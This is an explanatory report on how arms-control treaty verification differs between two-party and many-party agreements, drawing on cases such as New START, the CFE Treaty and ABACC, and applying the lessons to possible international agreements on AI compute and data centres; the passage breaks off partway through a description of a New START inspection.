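# How treaty verification changes with the number of parties, and what that means for agreements on AI

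## What verification is and the two usual ways of doing it

Treaty verification means checking whether states are keeping an agreement. It developed mostly around weapons. Governments that promised to scrap missiles or keep uranium in power stations wanted to know that the others were doing the same, and over several decades they developed methods ranging from spy satellites to visiting inspectors with seals and measuring instruments. More recently, researchers and some officials have asked whether those methods would work for an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. Part of the answer may depend on how many states sign. States have usually checked treaties between two states (two-party treaties) in one way and treaties among three or more (many-party treaties) in another.

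### Monitoring, verification and declarations

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party (a state bound by the treaty) is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party complies. For example, photographing a new building by satellite is monitoring, while deciding whether the building breaks the treaty is verification. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, treats monitoring as the part of verification that supplies the facts.

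The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) splits verification into five components. The treaty's wording defines what counts as a violation, monitoring systems gather data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then evaluate the result and, if they conclude that something is wrong, try to resolve it by raising it with the other side or, in extreme cases, leaving the treaty. The evaluation is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because the evidence almost always leaves some doubt and somebody has to decide whether the doubt matters. Better satellites don't remove the need for that judgment, because two governments can look at the same photograph and disagree, and if the treaty's wording is vague, both may have a case.

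Under most modern treaties, each party also submits a declaration, its own report of the sites, items or activities that the treaty covers. Inspectors can then check whether the declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Suppose a state declares twelve data centres holding 200,000 AI chips. Inspectors can visit all twelve and count the chips, and if the numbers match, the declaration is correct. Those counts can't directly show whether the declaration is complete, because the state may have a thirteenth data centre. To check for completeness, inspectors have to look for undeclared sites, places where covered activity happens without having been reported. They don't know in advance where such sites might be, so they depend on indirect signs such as satellite images, purchase records, informants or inconsistencies in accounts. Inspectors can finish checking correctness, but a search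 for undeclared sites has no definite end, so they have to decide when they have searched enough.

The distinction comes from the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, but it applies to anything a state might hide. A system that checks only correctness can mislead. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a cheating state may use verification to claim that it is complying, and honest counts at its declared sites would support that claim.

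### How much detection is enough

No verification system catches every violation, so governments have had to decide what would be good enough. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, gave the best-known answer in the 1988 Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, and so deny the other side the benefit of it. The Congressional Research Service describes past US practice in nearly the same terms.

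The test tolerates violations that stay small. How small depends on the treaty, since ten hidden missiles change little when each side has thousands but a great deal when each side has twenty. Speed matters too, because a violation that takes five years to give an advantage leaves more time for discovery than one that takes five months.

Nitze's test also assumes that a state can respond to a violation. A superpower that discovers hidden missiles can build more of its own, but most members of a many-party treaty would have to rely on allies or on the UN Security Council. UNIDIR and VERTIC allow for this by describing the other parties as responding "either individually or collectively". A collective response takes time to organise, so parties that have to agree on what to do may need to detect the same violation earlier.

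The handbook lists deterrence and confidence-building as purposes of verification alongside detection. It argues that a system need not be perfect to deter, because a would-be violator cannot be sure of staying hidden. That seems right for a state that minds being caught, but verification does little to deter one that has decided to accept the consequences.

### The two standard models

In the two-party model, each state monitors the other. It relies mainly on national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and signals intelligence, used from outside the other's territory. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems even without a treaty because they want the intelligence. Since the 1980s, their treaties have added data exchanges and on-site inspections, which happen only because a treaty provides for them. Each side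 sends its own officials to inspect the other, an arrangement called reciprocal inspection. New START, the nuclear arms treaty that entered into force in 2011, worked this way. Each government draws its own conclusions, and no third body decides who is right.

In the many-party model, a common inspectorate carries out verification on behalf of all the parties. They can create one in the treaty or use an existing organisation, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty uses the IAEA. Each party sends its declarations to the inspectorate, whose international staff visit sites and report what they find. A council of member states then decides what to do about a suspected violation. A small country with no satellites gets much the same assurance as a large one, but every party must rely on inspectors it did not choose, and most never see the raw evidence.

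The two models can be compared on cost, intrusiveness, trust in the inspectors, and detection of cheating, which the other three are meant to support. Cost includes both money and trained people. Intrusiveness is how much inspectors see and disturb, including secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Trust matters because inspectors may be spies for a rival or too timid to report what they find. These criteria are hard to compare one at a time. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that detection depends partly on what the parties will pay and partly on how much intrusion they accept, so a model that looks better at catching violations may simply have had more money or more access.

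### Why the number of parties could matter

The simplest reason for many parties to share an inspectorate is that it requires fewer inspecting relationships. If each of *n* parties inspects every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) relationships, which means 2 for two parties, 90 for ten and 35,910 for 190. With a common inspectorate there are only *n*. In practice, without one, a few strong states would do most of the inspecting, which raises the question of what the other parties would gain.

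Reciprocity also changes with the number of parties. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, the usual rule in arms control is that a party that wants deep access to others must accept equal access to itself. Between two states with similar arsenals, this rule needs little outside enforcement, since a state that obstructs an inspection can expect the same treatment. The rule is weaker among many states because some have plenty to inspect and others have almost nothing. A state with no relevant sites gives up little by demanding strict inspections. Each extra party is also one more government that might learn a secret.

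New START and IAEA safeguards differ in more than the number of parties. New START covered deployed nuclear weapons, while safeguards cover material that is mostly in civilian industry. The parties to New START were two rivals rich enough to own satellite fleets, whereas most states under safeguards have no rival in nuclear arms and many are poor. Any of these differences could explain why the two systems look as they do. Cases that break the pattern are more useful. About thirty states joined the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and their own officers inspected one another. Argentina and Brazil set up a common inspectorate for their nuclear material, although they are only two states. So the number of parties does not determine which model a treaty uses, but it may make one more likely.

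### Why AI proposals start with chips and data centres

An AI agreement would need something that inspectors can find and count. AI models are poorly suited to this because a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who holds the files can copy them. Examining a model does not help much either, because current techniques cannot reliably verify its inner workings to another party, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Most proposals therefore begin with compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips.

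The board gives five reasons for thinking that compute can be checked. It is necessary, because training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of it, and that amount had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because the chips sit in large clusters in physical buildings. It is excludable, meaning that chips can be kept from somebody, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable in units such as operations per second. Finally, it is concentrated, with a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and few companies able to afford training at the largest scale. A verification system could therefore start with the agreement of a fairly small group of parties.

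Proposals usually attach their rules to a training run, the computation that produces or improves a model, and apply them only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, a domestic law and no treaty, uses a threshold of this kind: it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A rough calculation gives a sense of what that means physically:

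operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and is used at 40% of capacity, a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 2,900 such chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁷ needs about 290,000. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the smaller cluster draws about 4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial sites, and the larger draws about 400, the output of a mid-sized power station. A lower threshold therefore covers more models but makes cheating harder to spot, because inspectors must find much smaller facilities.

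The UN Scientific Advisory Board names several weaknesses in using compute for verification. Smugglers can divert chips before they reach a declared site. A developer can rent capacity in another country, which is a problem for a treaty with few parties. Basic facts such as a data centre's location or size may reveal other secrets. Nitze's test is also hard to apply to compute. No government has defined a militarily significant training run, and if a run takes 100 days, the time to respond may be shorter than that. Once the run is over, the violator has the model and keeps it even if the data centre is shut down.

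### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No AI agreement that governments have published provides for inspections of data centres, chips or models. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other.

They took that step in September 2026, when both sides announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, with a session due in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American proposal for the alert system had left export controls on chips out of the discussion. The omission is notable because AI verification would depend heavily on knowing where chips are.

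In the terms used above, the channel is a kind of declaration. Each side reports its own incidents, and the other has no agreed way of checking whether a report is correct or whether silence means that nothing happened. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave an expected agenda for November that included which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a side fails to report one, but not inspections.

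Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described no way to check this, and it is hard to think of a good one, since satellite images don't show whether an officer or a machine approved a decision. It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place as a separate session. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month. The article called the incident channel a good first step that works only after something has gone wrong, and urged the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful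 system.

Talks among larger groups have made no more progress. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Trump publicly opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

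## Choosing who inspects: the parties themselves or a common body

Full reciprocal inspection, in which every party inspects every other, requires *n*(*n* − 1) inspecting relationships among *n* parties, while a common inspectorate requires *n*. The totals are equal for two parties, but three parties need 6 relationships under reciprocal inspection and 3 under a common inspectorate, and thirty parties need 870 and 30. A thirty-first party would add 60 relationships under reciprocal inspection but only one under a common inspectorate.

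A relationship in this sense is a right to inspect. It takes work before anybody travels, because two governments have to agree on points of entry, visas, escorts, languages and permitted instruments, and the visits themselves take more. If every party used each of its rights once a year, a member of a thirty-party treaty would receive 29 foreign teams, and a member of a 190-party treaty would receive 189, or about one every two days. Most of those 189 teams would look at things that earlier teams had already seen.

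Real treaties don't come close to this, since a few strong states would do most of the inspecting. If only five of the 190 parties inspected, the number of relationships would fall to 945. The arithmetic gives an upper limit on the trouble that reciprocal inspection can cause, and the actual amount depends on which states want to inspect which others.

### Why a larger treaty might need a common body

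In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) conjecture that centralisation increases with the number of actors. They call an institution centralised when a single body performs important tasks, such as distributing information, making bargaining easier or helping with enforcement.

They argue that a common body can replace many separate negotiations, stop states from duplicating each other's work, and spread information. When two states cooperate, they need only watch each other. In a large group, a state may cheat one member and carry on dealing with the rest, so the threat of punishment works only if the others find out. A central "director" can collect reports and tell everyone who broke the rules. The International Coffee Organization did something like this when it added up importing countries' reports of what each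 exporter had shipped.

The conjecture rests on four assumptions: states design institutions deliberately to serve their interests, they value future gains enough to cooperate, institutions cost something to set up and run, and states dislike risk. Dislike of risk works against centralisation because governments worry that an international agency will waste money or expand its powers. Koremenos and colleagues therefore expect centralisation to stay low overall, and predict only that it will be higher with more parties, other things being equal. They argue for the conjecture informally and do not derive it from a mathematical model.

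Centralisation also covers more than inspection. A shared database would count, as would a committee that decides which state visits which site. Besides the number of parties, they also expect more centralisation when states can't easily observe each other's behaviour and when the temptation to cheat is strong. Two nuclear rivals have both problems, so under this theory they too have a reason to set up a common inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up joint commissions to discuss complaints, but did the inspecting themselves.

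How states get their information also matters. Abbott (1993), in *Trust but Verify*, examined the major arms control treaties of the previous thirty years and distinguished two strategies. A state can use its own resources to find out what others are doing, which Abbott calls verification (a narrower sense than usual), or it can gather information about itself and give it to the others, which he calls assurance. He too assumes that states fit their agreements to their strategic situation, and he stresses how uncertain they are about one another.

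Checking on the other parties costs a state more with each party that joins, whereas a declaration takes about as much work to prepare for one reader as for 189. That makes self-reporting attractive in a large treaty, but a state with a secret factory will leave it out of its declaration. A common inspectorate lets the parties share the cost of checking, so they need not rely wholly on declarations.

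Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, gives the number of parties a much smaller role. Dai starts from who suffers when a state breaks a treaty, whether their governments want to protect them, and whether the victims can easily tell what happened and who did it. If a government puts up an illegal trade barrier, foreign exporters notice at once and complain to their own governments, so a treaty organisation has little to detect. When a state arms in secret, the victims are other states, which have every reason to protect themselves but may see no sign of the arming until late. Dai argues that states must then either monitor each other or pay a treaty organisation to do it. The number of parties matters only at this point, as a background condition, because a treaty organisation tends to be more efficient when more countries take part.

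Dai assumes that governments make the decisions, follow their interests and try to save effort, and does not claim that the resulting system catches the most violations. Funding is a further problem because each party would prefer that the others pay for good inspections. Dai answers that a few states may care enough, and be rich enough, to pay the whole cost if they have to. A secret AI training run looks like one of Dai's hard cases because it may cause no visible harm while it is under way.

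Neither Dai nor Koremenos and colleagues name a number of parties at which states should switch from one model to the other. States' past choices are a more useful guide on this question.

### What states have chosen

The most direct evidence comes from a database of arms control agreements at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Several teams worked with it during a two-day research sprint in April 2026. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts the database's 99 compliance mechanisms, which date from 1959 to 2015, by who inspects. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In many-party treaties, they do so under 20 of 38 (53%), while a body created by the treaty inspects under 10 (26%) and an existing outside body under 8 (21%).

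So two states nearly always inspect each other, but larger groups do not nearly always use a common inspectorate. They split about evenly.

The sprint's outputs differ on how many treaties the mechanisms come from. Chennery's team gives 31, while Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, give 33. The percentages don't depend on which count is right, but anyone using the data for more detailed analysis should resolve the discrepancy first.

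Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that multilateral agreements use common bodies roughly ten times as often as bilateral ones (47.4% against 4.9%). They offer two explanations. Hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. Neutrality would matter even if coordination were easy, and it could matter as much to two parties as to fifty.

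According to Chennery and colleagues, common bodies tend to get access to wider areas, while reciprocal inspectors concentrate on individual items. That would make sense if rivals mostly wanted to count particular weapons and international inspectors mostly wanted to know what was happening across a whole plant. Common bodies also carry out most of the challenge inspections in the data and use remote monitoring far more often than reciprocal inspectors do.

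Weapons treaties are a small and unusual group, so it helps to know whether the pattern holds for treaties in general. In *Information & International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) coded a random sample of 235 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. Their paper is an unfinished draft, but it usefully separates the decision to monitor from the decision to let someone other than the parties do it.

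Increasing the number of parties from two to the average raised the probability that an agreement provided for monitoring by only about four percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.101). The number of parties did have a clear effect on whether states delegated monitoring (*p* below 0.001). For agreements where states could not easily observe each other and also faced other obstacles to cooperation, such as a temptation to cheat, the same increase raised the probability of delegated monitoring from 63.4% to 71.2%.

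The effect may look weak partly because it reflects a small change in the number of parties. Koremenos and Raustiala used the logarithm of the number of parties, so going from two to three counts as much as going from 20 to 30. On that scale, the average in their sample is just under four parties. Their published equation gives a probability of about 90% for 30 parties and about 97% for 190.

These percentages shouldn't be carried over to weapons treaties. For a two-party security agreement with the same difficulties, the equation gives roughly 53%, whereas only 5% of the two-party mechanisms in the Alva Myrdal Centre's data involve a common body. Definitions explain part of the gap, since Koremenos and Raustiala treat private investors as delegated monitors if they can bring a complaint. They also assume in their equation that the number of parties has the same effect in every field. But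 the two superpowers, which signed most of the two-party weapons treaties, may simply have been less willing than other pairs of states to let anyone else do the checking.

Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), reports from the same research project that just over half of the agreements in the random sample provide for monitoring. Intergovernmental organisations take part in monitoring 63% of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The earlier draft put the disarmament figure at 56%, or five agreements out of nine, so adding or dropping a single agreement changes it by several points. Member states also did some of the monitoring in six of those nine, so at least two agreements used both, and states do not always have to choose between them.

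*21st Century Trust Issues* (Moheb 2021), an undergraduate thesis at the University of California San Diego, found no significant link between the number of parties to an arms control agreement and the number of verification methods it included (*p* = 0.146). The thesis covered 45 agreements from 1925 to 2010 and counted how many of five methods each one included: national technical means, exchanges of information, unattended monitoring devices, "selective" inspections (which the host can refuse), and unrestricted inspections.

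The number of parties did correlate with some of the individual methods. A hundred additional parties were associated with a probability of provisions for national technical means about 22 percentage points lower (*p* = 0.045). Selective inspections were 35 percentage points more likely when a third party had a role in verification (*p* = 0.018). After controlling for third parties and for the combined power of the member states, Moheb also found fewer unrestricted inspections as the number of parties rose. This is hard to interpret because adding states also increases their combined power, which had the opposite effect. In a treaty that includes nearly every state, the two effects roughly cancel.

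With 45 agreements and a separate set of regressions for each method, one or two results could easily look significant by chance. The finding on national technical means has some independent support. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten clauses against interfering with such means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in two-party treaties. But both findings concern what treaties mention, and a state with satellites can use them to watch members of a many-party treaty whether or not the text says so.

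### How far the number of parties explains the pattern

The 95% and 53% are percentages of mechanisms, not treaties. If two states agree on ten kinds of visit, all ten are counted, even though the negotiators may have decided only once that each side would send its own inspectors. With 99 mechanisms from about thirty treaties, the average treaty is counted about three times, and the most elaborate ones many more. The number of independent decisions is therefore closer to thirty than to 99. A gap this wide might well remain if treaties were counted instead, but the exact figures are not reliable as probabilities for the next treaty.

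The evidence on two-party agreements also comes largely from one pair of states. Moheb counted 15 such agreements, most of them between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Both sides had large arsenals, satellites, plenty of trained officers and a deep distrust of outsiders. A pair of states without those things might choose differently.

The kind of inspection states want may also partly determine how many parties a treaty has. Koremenos and colleagues separate the number of states an issue concerns from the number that become members, which is a design choice. They also conjecture that states restrict membership when cheating is a serious problem. A government that wants to inspect another's missile bases may keep the talks small for that reason. Small treaties would then have close reciprocal inspection even if the number of parties had no effect on inspection.

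The type of weapon might also explain who inspects, because many-party treaties have more often dealt with materials that civilian industry also uses. Chemical weapons allow a rough comparison with the type of weapon held constant. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons and inspect each other, although it never took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban signed three years later, gave the inspections to a new organisation in The Hague. This is only one case, but it suggests that the number of parties has some effect of its own.

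The Centre's data allow a broader look at weapon type. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification intensity of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six factors: the number of mechanisms and the depth of access (weighted 2.0 each), how automatically inspections start and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5 each), and, with lower weights, the independence of the inspectors and provisions for national technical means.

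| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons) | two | 58.69 |
| New START | two | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | two | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | many | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | many | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | many | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | many | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | many | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. But biological weapons are among the most dangerous, and their treaty scored under 19, so danger is not the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains more. The two superpowers had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks from each other. The researchers conclude that many-party settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

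The scoring itself may produce some of that result. If a US–Soviet treaty lists a dozen kinds of inspection and an international agency has one broad right of access, the treaty will score higher on number of mechanisms, even if the agency would be just as likely to find a violation. The Iran deal also doesn't fit the theory of symmetry well. Seven states and the European Union took part, the IAEA inspected, and the deal scored almost as high as the INF Treaty, even though only Iran had to open its nuclear sites under the deal. Strong verification seems possible when either two equals or a group of powerful states insist on it.

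The low scores also help explain why so many mechanisms in many-party treaties are reciprocal. The Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members send observers to each other's stations, and the Seabed Treaty lets parties observe each other's activities on the ocean floor. Provisions like these are easy to write, and a state that never uses them spends nothing. They show that negotiators can agree on reciprocal rights in a large treaty, but not that a large group can run a demanding system of reciprocal inspections. Europe provides the best test of that.

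### Thirty parties and no common inspectorate: the CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, limited the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Twenty-two states signed it in 1990, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia later raised the number of parties to thirty. The parties' own officers carried out the inspections.

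The formula gives 462 inspecting relationships for twenty-two parties and 870 for thirty. But NATO members had little reason to inspect one another. Counting only relationships between the two alliances reduces the original 462 to 192 (2 × 16 × 6). The treaty therefore worked more like an agreement between two sides at the start.

Quotas then kept the number of visits down. Each state declared its "objects of verification", roughly the military units and depots that held equipment limited by the treaty. Once the main reductions were over, it had to accept a yearly number of inspections equal to 15% of those objects, and no single state could claim more than half of these inspections. A country with 200 objects would accept 30 such inspections a year, whether three or 29 other states wanted to inspect it. Because the quota depended on the host's number of objects, new parties did not add to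 its burden. This greatly weakens the *n*(*n* − 1) argument.

The quotas also meant that allies who didn't talk to each other might use up scarce inspections on the same bases. NATO therefore had a committee to coordinate verification, and Moheb describes how members could use a joint database and train multinational inspection teams. The parties carried out more than 3,000 inspections and destroyed about 50,000 pieces of equipment. NATO's coordination fits the conjecture about numbers better than it first appears to, because member states centralised planning, training and records even though their own officers kept doing the inspecting.

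Reciprocity also gave the parties a way to respond to one member without shutting down the whole system. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, and in 2011 the United States and many of its allies stopped exchanging treaty data with Russia but continued to exchange it with the other parties. Russia did not return, and it left the treaty altogether in 2023. But each state could decide how to respond without waiting for an international council to vote.

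Thirty states that were not divided into two alliances would find this system harder to copy. They would have no obvious partners to share quotas and results with, and many more pairs of states would have some reason to inspect each other.

### Two parties and a common agency: ABACC

Argentina and Brazil chose a common body to carry out inspections. During the 1980s both had uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and neither had joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. The agency keeps accounts of nuclear material in both countries and sends inspectors to check them.

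Most of ABACC's inspectors come from the two countries' own nuclear institutions. Brazilians inspect plants in Argentina and Argentines inspect plants in Brazil, much as in reciprocal inspection. But during a mission the inspectors work for the agency, follow its procedures and report to it. A commission with two members from each country supervises the agency.

The two countries cannot have chosen a common body to reduce the number of inspecting relationships, because it doesn't do so when there are only two parties. Other motives are more plausible. Both countries had to account for nuclear material continuously, and a permanent staff with one accounting system suits that better than occasional visits by a rival's officers. Neither had spy satellites to fall back on. Perhaps most importantly, they also had to convince countries that sold nuclear technology, and governments that worried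 about a Latin American bomb, which wanted to know what was happening in the plants too.

ABACC alone did not satisfy outsiders, who could suspect an agency belonging to two friendly governments of helping them cover for each other. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a further agreement that brought in IAEA inspectors as well. The two agencies coordinate their work, but each has to reach its own conclusion. Sharing an inspection body does not by itself make it neutral, and its value to a given state depends on who controls it.

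### What should decide the choice

When choosing who inspects, it is more useful to count the parties that have something to inspect and the parties that are willing and able to inspect it. The number of signatures alone will often give the wrong answer. For example, an agreement on AI computing might have 100 members, of which ten have large data centres. If all 100 may inspect those ten, there are 990 inspecting relationships. If the ten inspect only each other, there are 90, and quotas like those in the CFE Treaty could keep the number of visits low. Reciprocal inspection might then be practical despite the large membership.

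Workload aside, the other 90 members would still have to believe the results. A state that sends its own inspectors sees the evidence for itself, but one that cannot has to trust someone else's account, and if the ten are rivals, it will hear ten different accounts. This is the best argument for a common inspectorate, and ABACC shows that it can apply even when only two states have signed. The argument is weaker when every state that needs convincing has its own inspectors.

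The choice of inspector also depends on how states would respond to a violation. A state that would respond alone, by building weapons or lifting its own limits, needs evidence that convinces its own leaders, and it may not want to show that evidence to anyone else. If states would have to respond together, most of them must accept the finding, and a neutral body is more likely to produce one they accept. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a purpose-built inspectorate for a many-party AI treaty, partly for this sort of reason.

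States can also divide the tasks between national inspectors and a common body. Under the CFE Treaty, each state ran its own inspections while NATO members shared planning and records. Argentina and Brazil had their own experts work for a joint agency. A treaty could have one body receive every declaration and keep the accounts, while leaving the most sensitive visits to the few states that would otherwise refuse to join. If the parties are two well-equipped rivals and nobody else needs convincing, a common inspectorate would add cost and give more people access to secrets, with no obvious gain for either side.

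## Monitoring between two parties: satellites, data exchange and reciprocal inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, spent about forty years working out how two rivals can check each other without a third party. Most of their treaties added to the verification methods of the one before. By the time of New START, the two governments followed a fixed order: they agreed on limits they could count, declared what they had, reported changes, watched each other by satellite, and sent inspectors to test a sample of the declarations.

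### Limits that the other side can count

In the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to count each other's weapons. Satellites could count missile silos, which take months to dig and stay in place, but not warheads, which are small enough to fit in a van. The Interim Agreement of 1972, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), therefore froze the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) and set no limit on warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, had separate rules for bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles. Satellites had to be able to tell these from other bombers, so the two governments agreed to build them with visible differences, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

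New START set three limits for each side: 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those out of service. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out the counting rules. Under the original START treaty of 1991, each missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. This is more accurate, but it depends on inspections because satellites can't see warheads under a nose cone. The negotiators kept a fixed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead although it can carry many. Neither side keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have been zero.

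The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no such rules. It capped each side at 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on a single day, 31 December 2012, without defining which warheads counted. The Congressional Research Service notes that each side declared its own number, and that neither could have broken the treaty before that date.

Rules about location also make checking easier. Under New START, silo missiles could be deployed only at declared bases, and a spare missile could be away from declared facilities only while travelling between two of them, for at most 30 days. Storing a missile anywhere else was a violation, so a satellite photograph could reveal one even if the total number of missiles was unknown.

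### Declarations, notifications and serial numbers

Within 45 days of New START's entry into force, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and the number of warheads they carried. Both sides updated their lists every six months. Between updates, they sent notifications through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices each government keeps for such messages. If one side took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, it had to notify the other within five days. It had to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other side a chance to watch by satellite. The two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first eleven months, or about five a day.

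Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the identifier with its own technology and could choose its size, but could never change the identifier. The same number had to appear on the missile's canister and on or near its launcher. Serial numbers can show whether the forty missiles at one base in March are the same forty that inspectors saw elsewhere in January, which a count alone can't show.

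The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* slightly overstates the value of the identifiers when it says they help inspectors ensure that they can count every missile and bomber. A cheating state could put the same number on two missiles, and inspectors would catch it only if they came across both, or found one at a location where the database didn't list that number.

### The rules that protect satellites

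Most daily monitoring relies on national technical means. Satellites repeatedly photograph the same places, and analysts compare the images to spot new silos or submarines under construction. Radar satellites can do this at night and through cloud. Ground radars and ships track test missiles in flight, while antennas pick up telemetry, the engineering data the missiles radio back to their makers. None of these methods shows what is inside buildings. Satellite orbits are also predictable, so the side under observation often knows when to hide its activities.

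Satellites are easy to blind or deceive, so the two superpowers wrote rules to protect them. According to Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, the term "national technical means" first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 as a polite name for spy satellites. Article XII required each side to use its satellites in line with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The ban on concealment did not require changes to current construction or overhaul practices, so a shipyard could keep an existing roof.

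The Interim Agreement had the same rules, and neither text defined which activities would impede verification. SALT II also banned deliberately denying telemetry where that would impede verification. But it did not specify which data the other side needed, so the state testing the missile decided what to encrypt. START banned encryption and required both sides to hand over tapes of the data. New START reduced this to an exchange of data on up to five launches a year. Under START, the parties had used telemetry to help check that neither was adding warheads to existing types of missile, and under New START inspectors counted the warheads directly.

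The rule against concealment always had limits. New START banned concealment at test ranges but allowed covers and weather shelters at missile bases, because a ban there would have disrupted normal operations.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in two-party treaties. They explain that satellites belong to individual states and that the clauses made this kind of surveillance lawful. The clauses are also a trade, and in 1972 only two countries had much to offer, because each had satellites it wanted to protect and some ability to attack the other's. A state with no satellites would give up its right to hide things and get little in return.

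However, the same two governments wrote nearly all of these clauses, and the wording in START and New START is virtually identical. The CFE Treaty is also at least one exception outside the Alva Myrdal Centre's data. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes how the parties to that treaty used national technical means under Article XV, which also forbids interference and concealment. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaty, so the bargain between satellite owners may partly explain these rules, but a treaty with many parties can contain them.

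### One New START inspection, from notice to warhead count

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight were Type Two, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors counted weapons that were out of service or confirmed that the other side had destroyed them.

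The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice before a Type One inspection of a Russian missile base, saying when its team would land but not which base it wanted to inspect. The team had up to ten members, all US citizens from an agreed list of no more than 300, and at least two had to speak Russian. They landed at one of two agreed points of entry, where Russian escorts examined their equipment. The inspectors could not use cameras themselves and had to ask the escorts to take any photographs they wanted.

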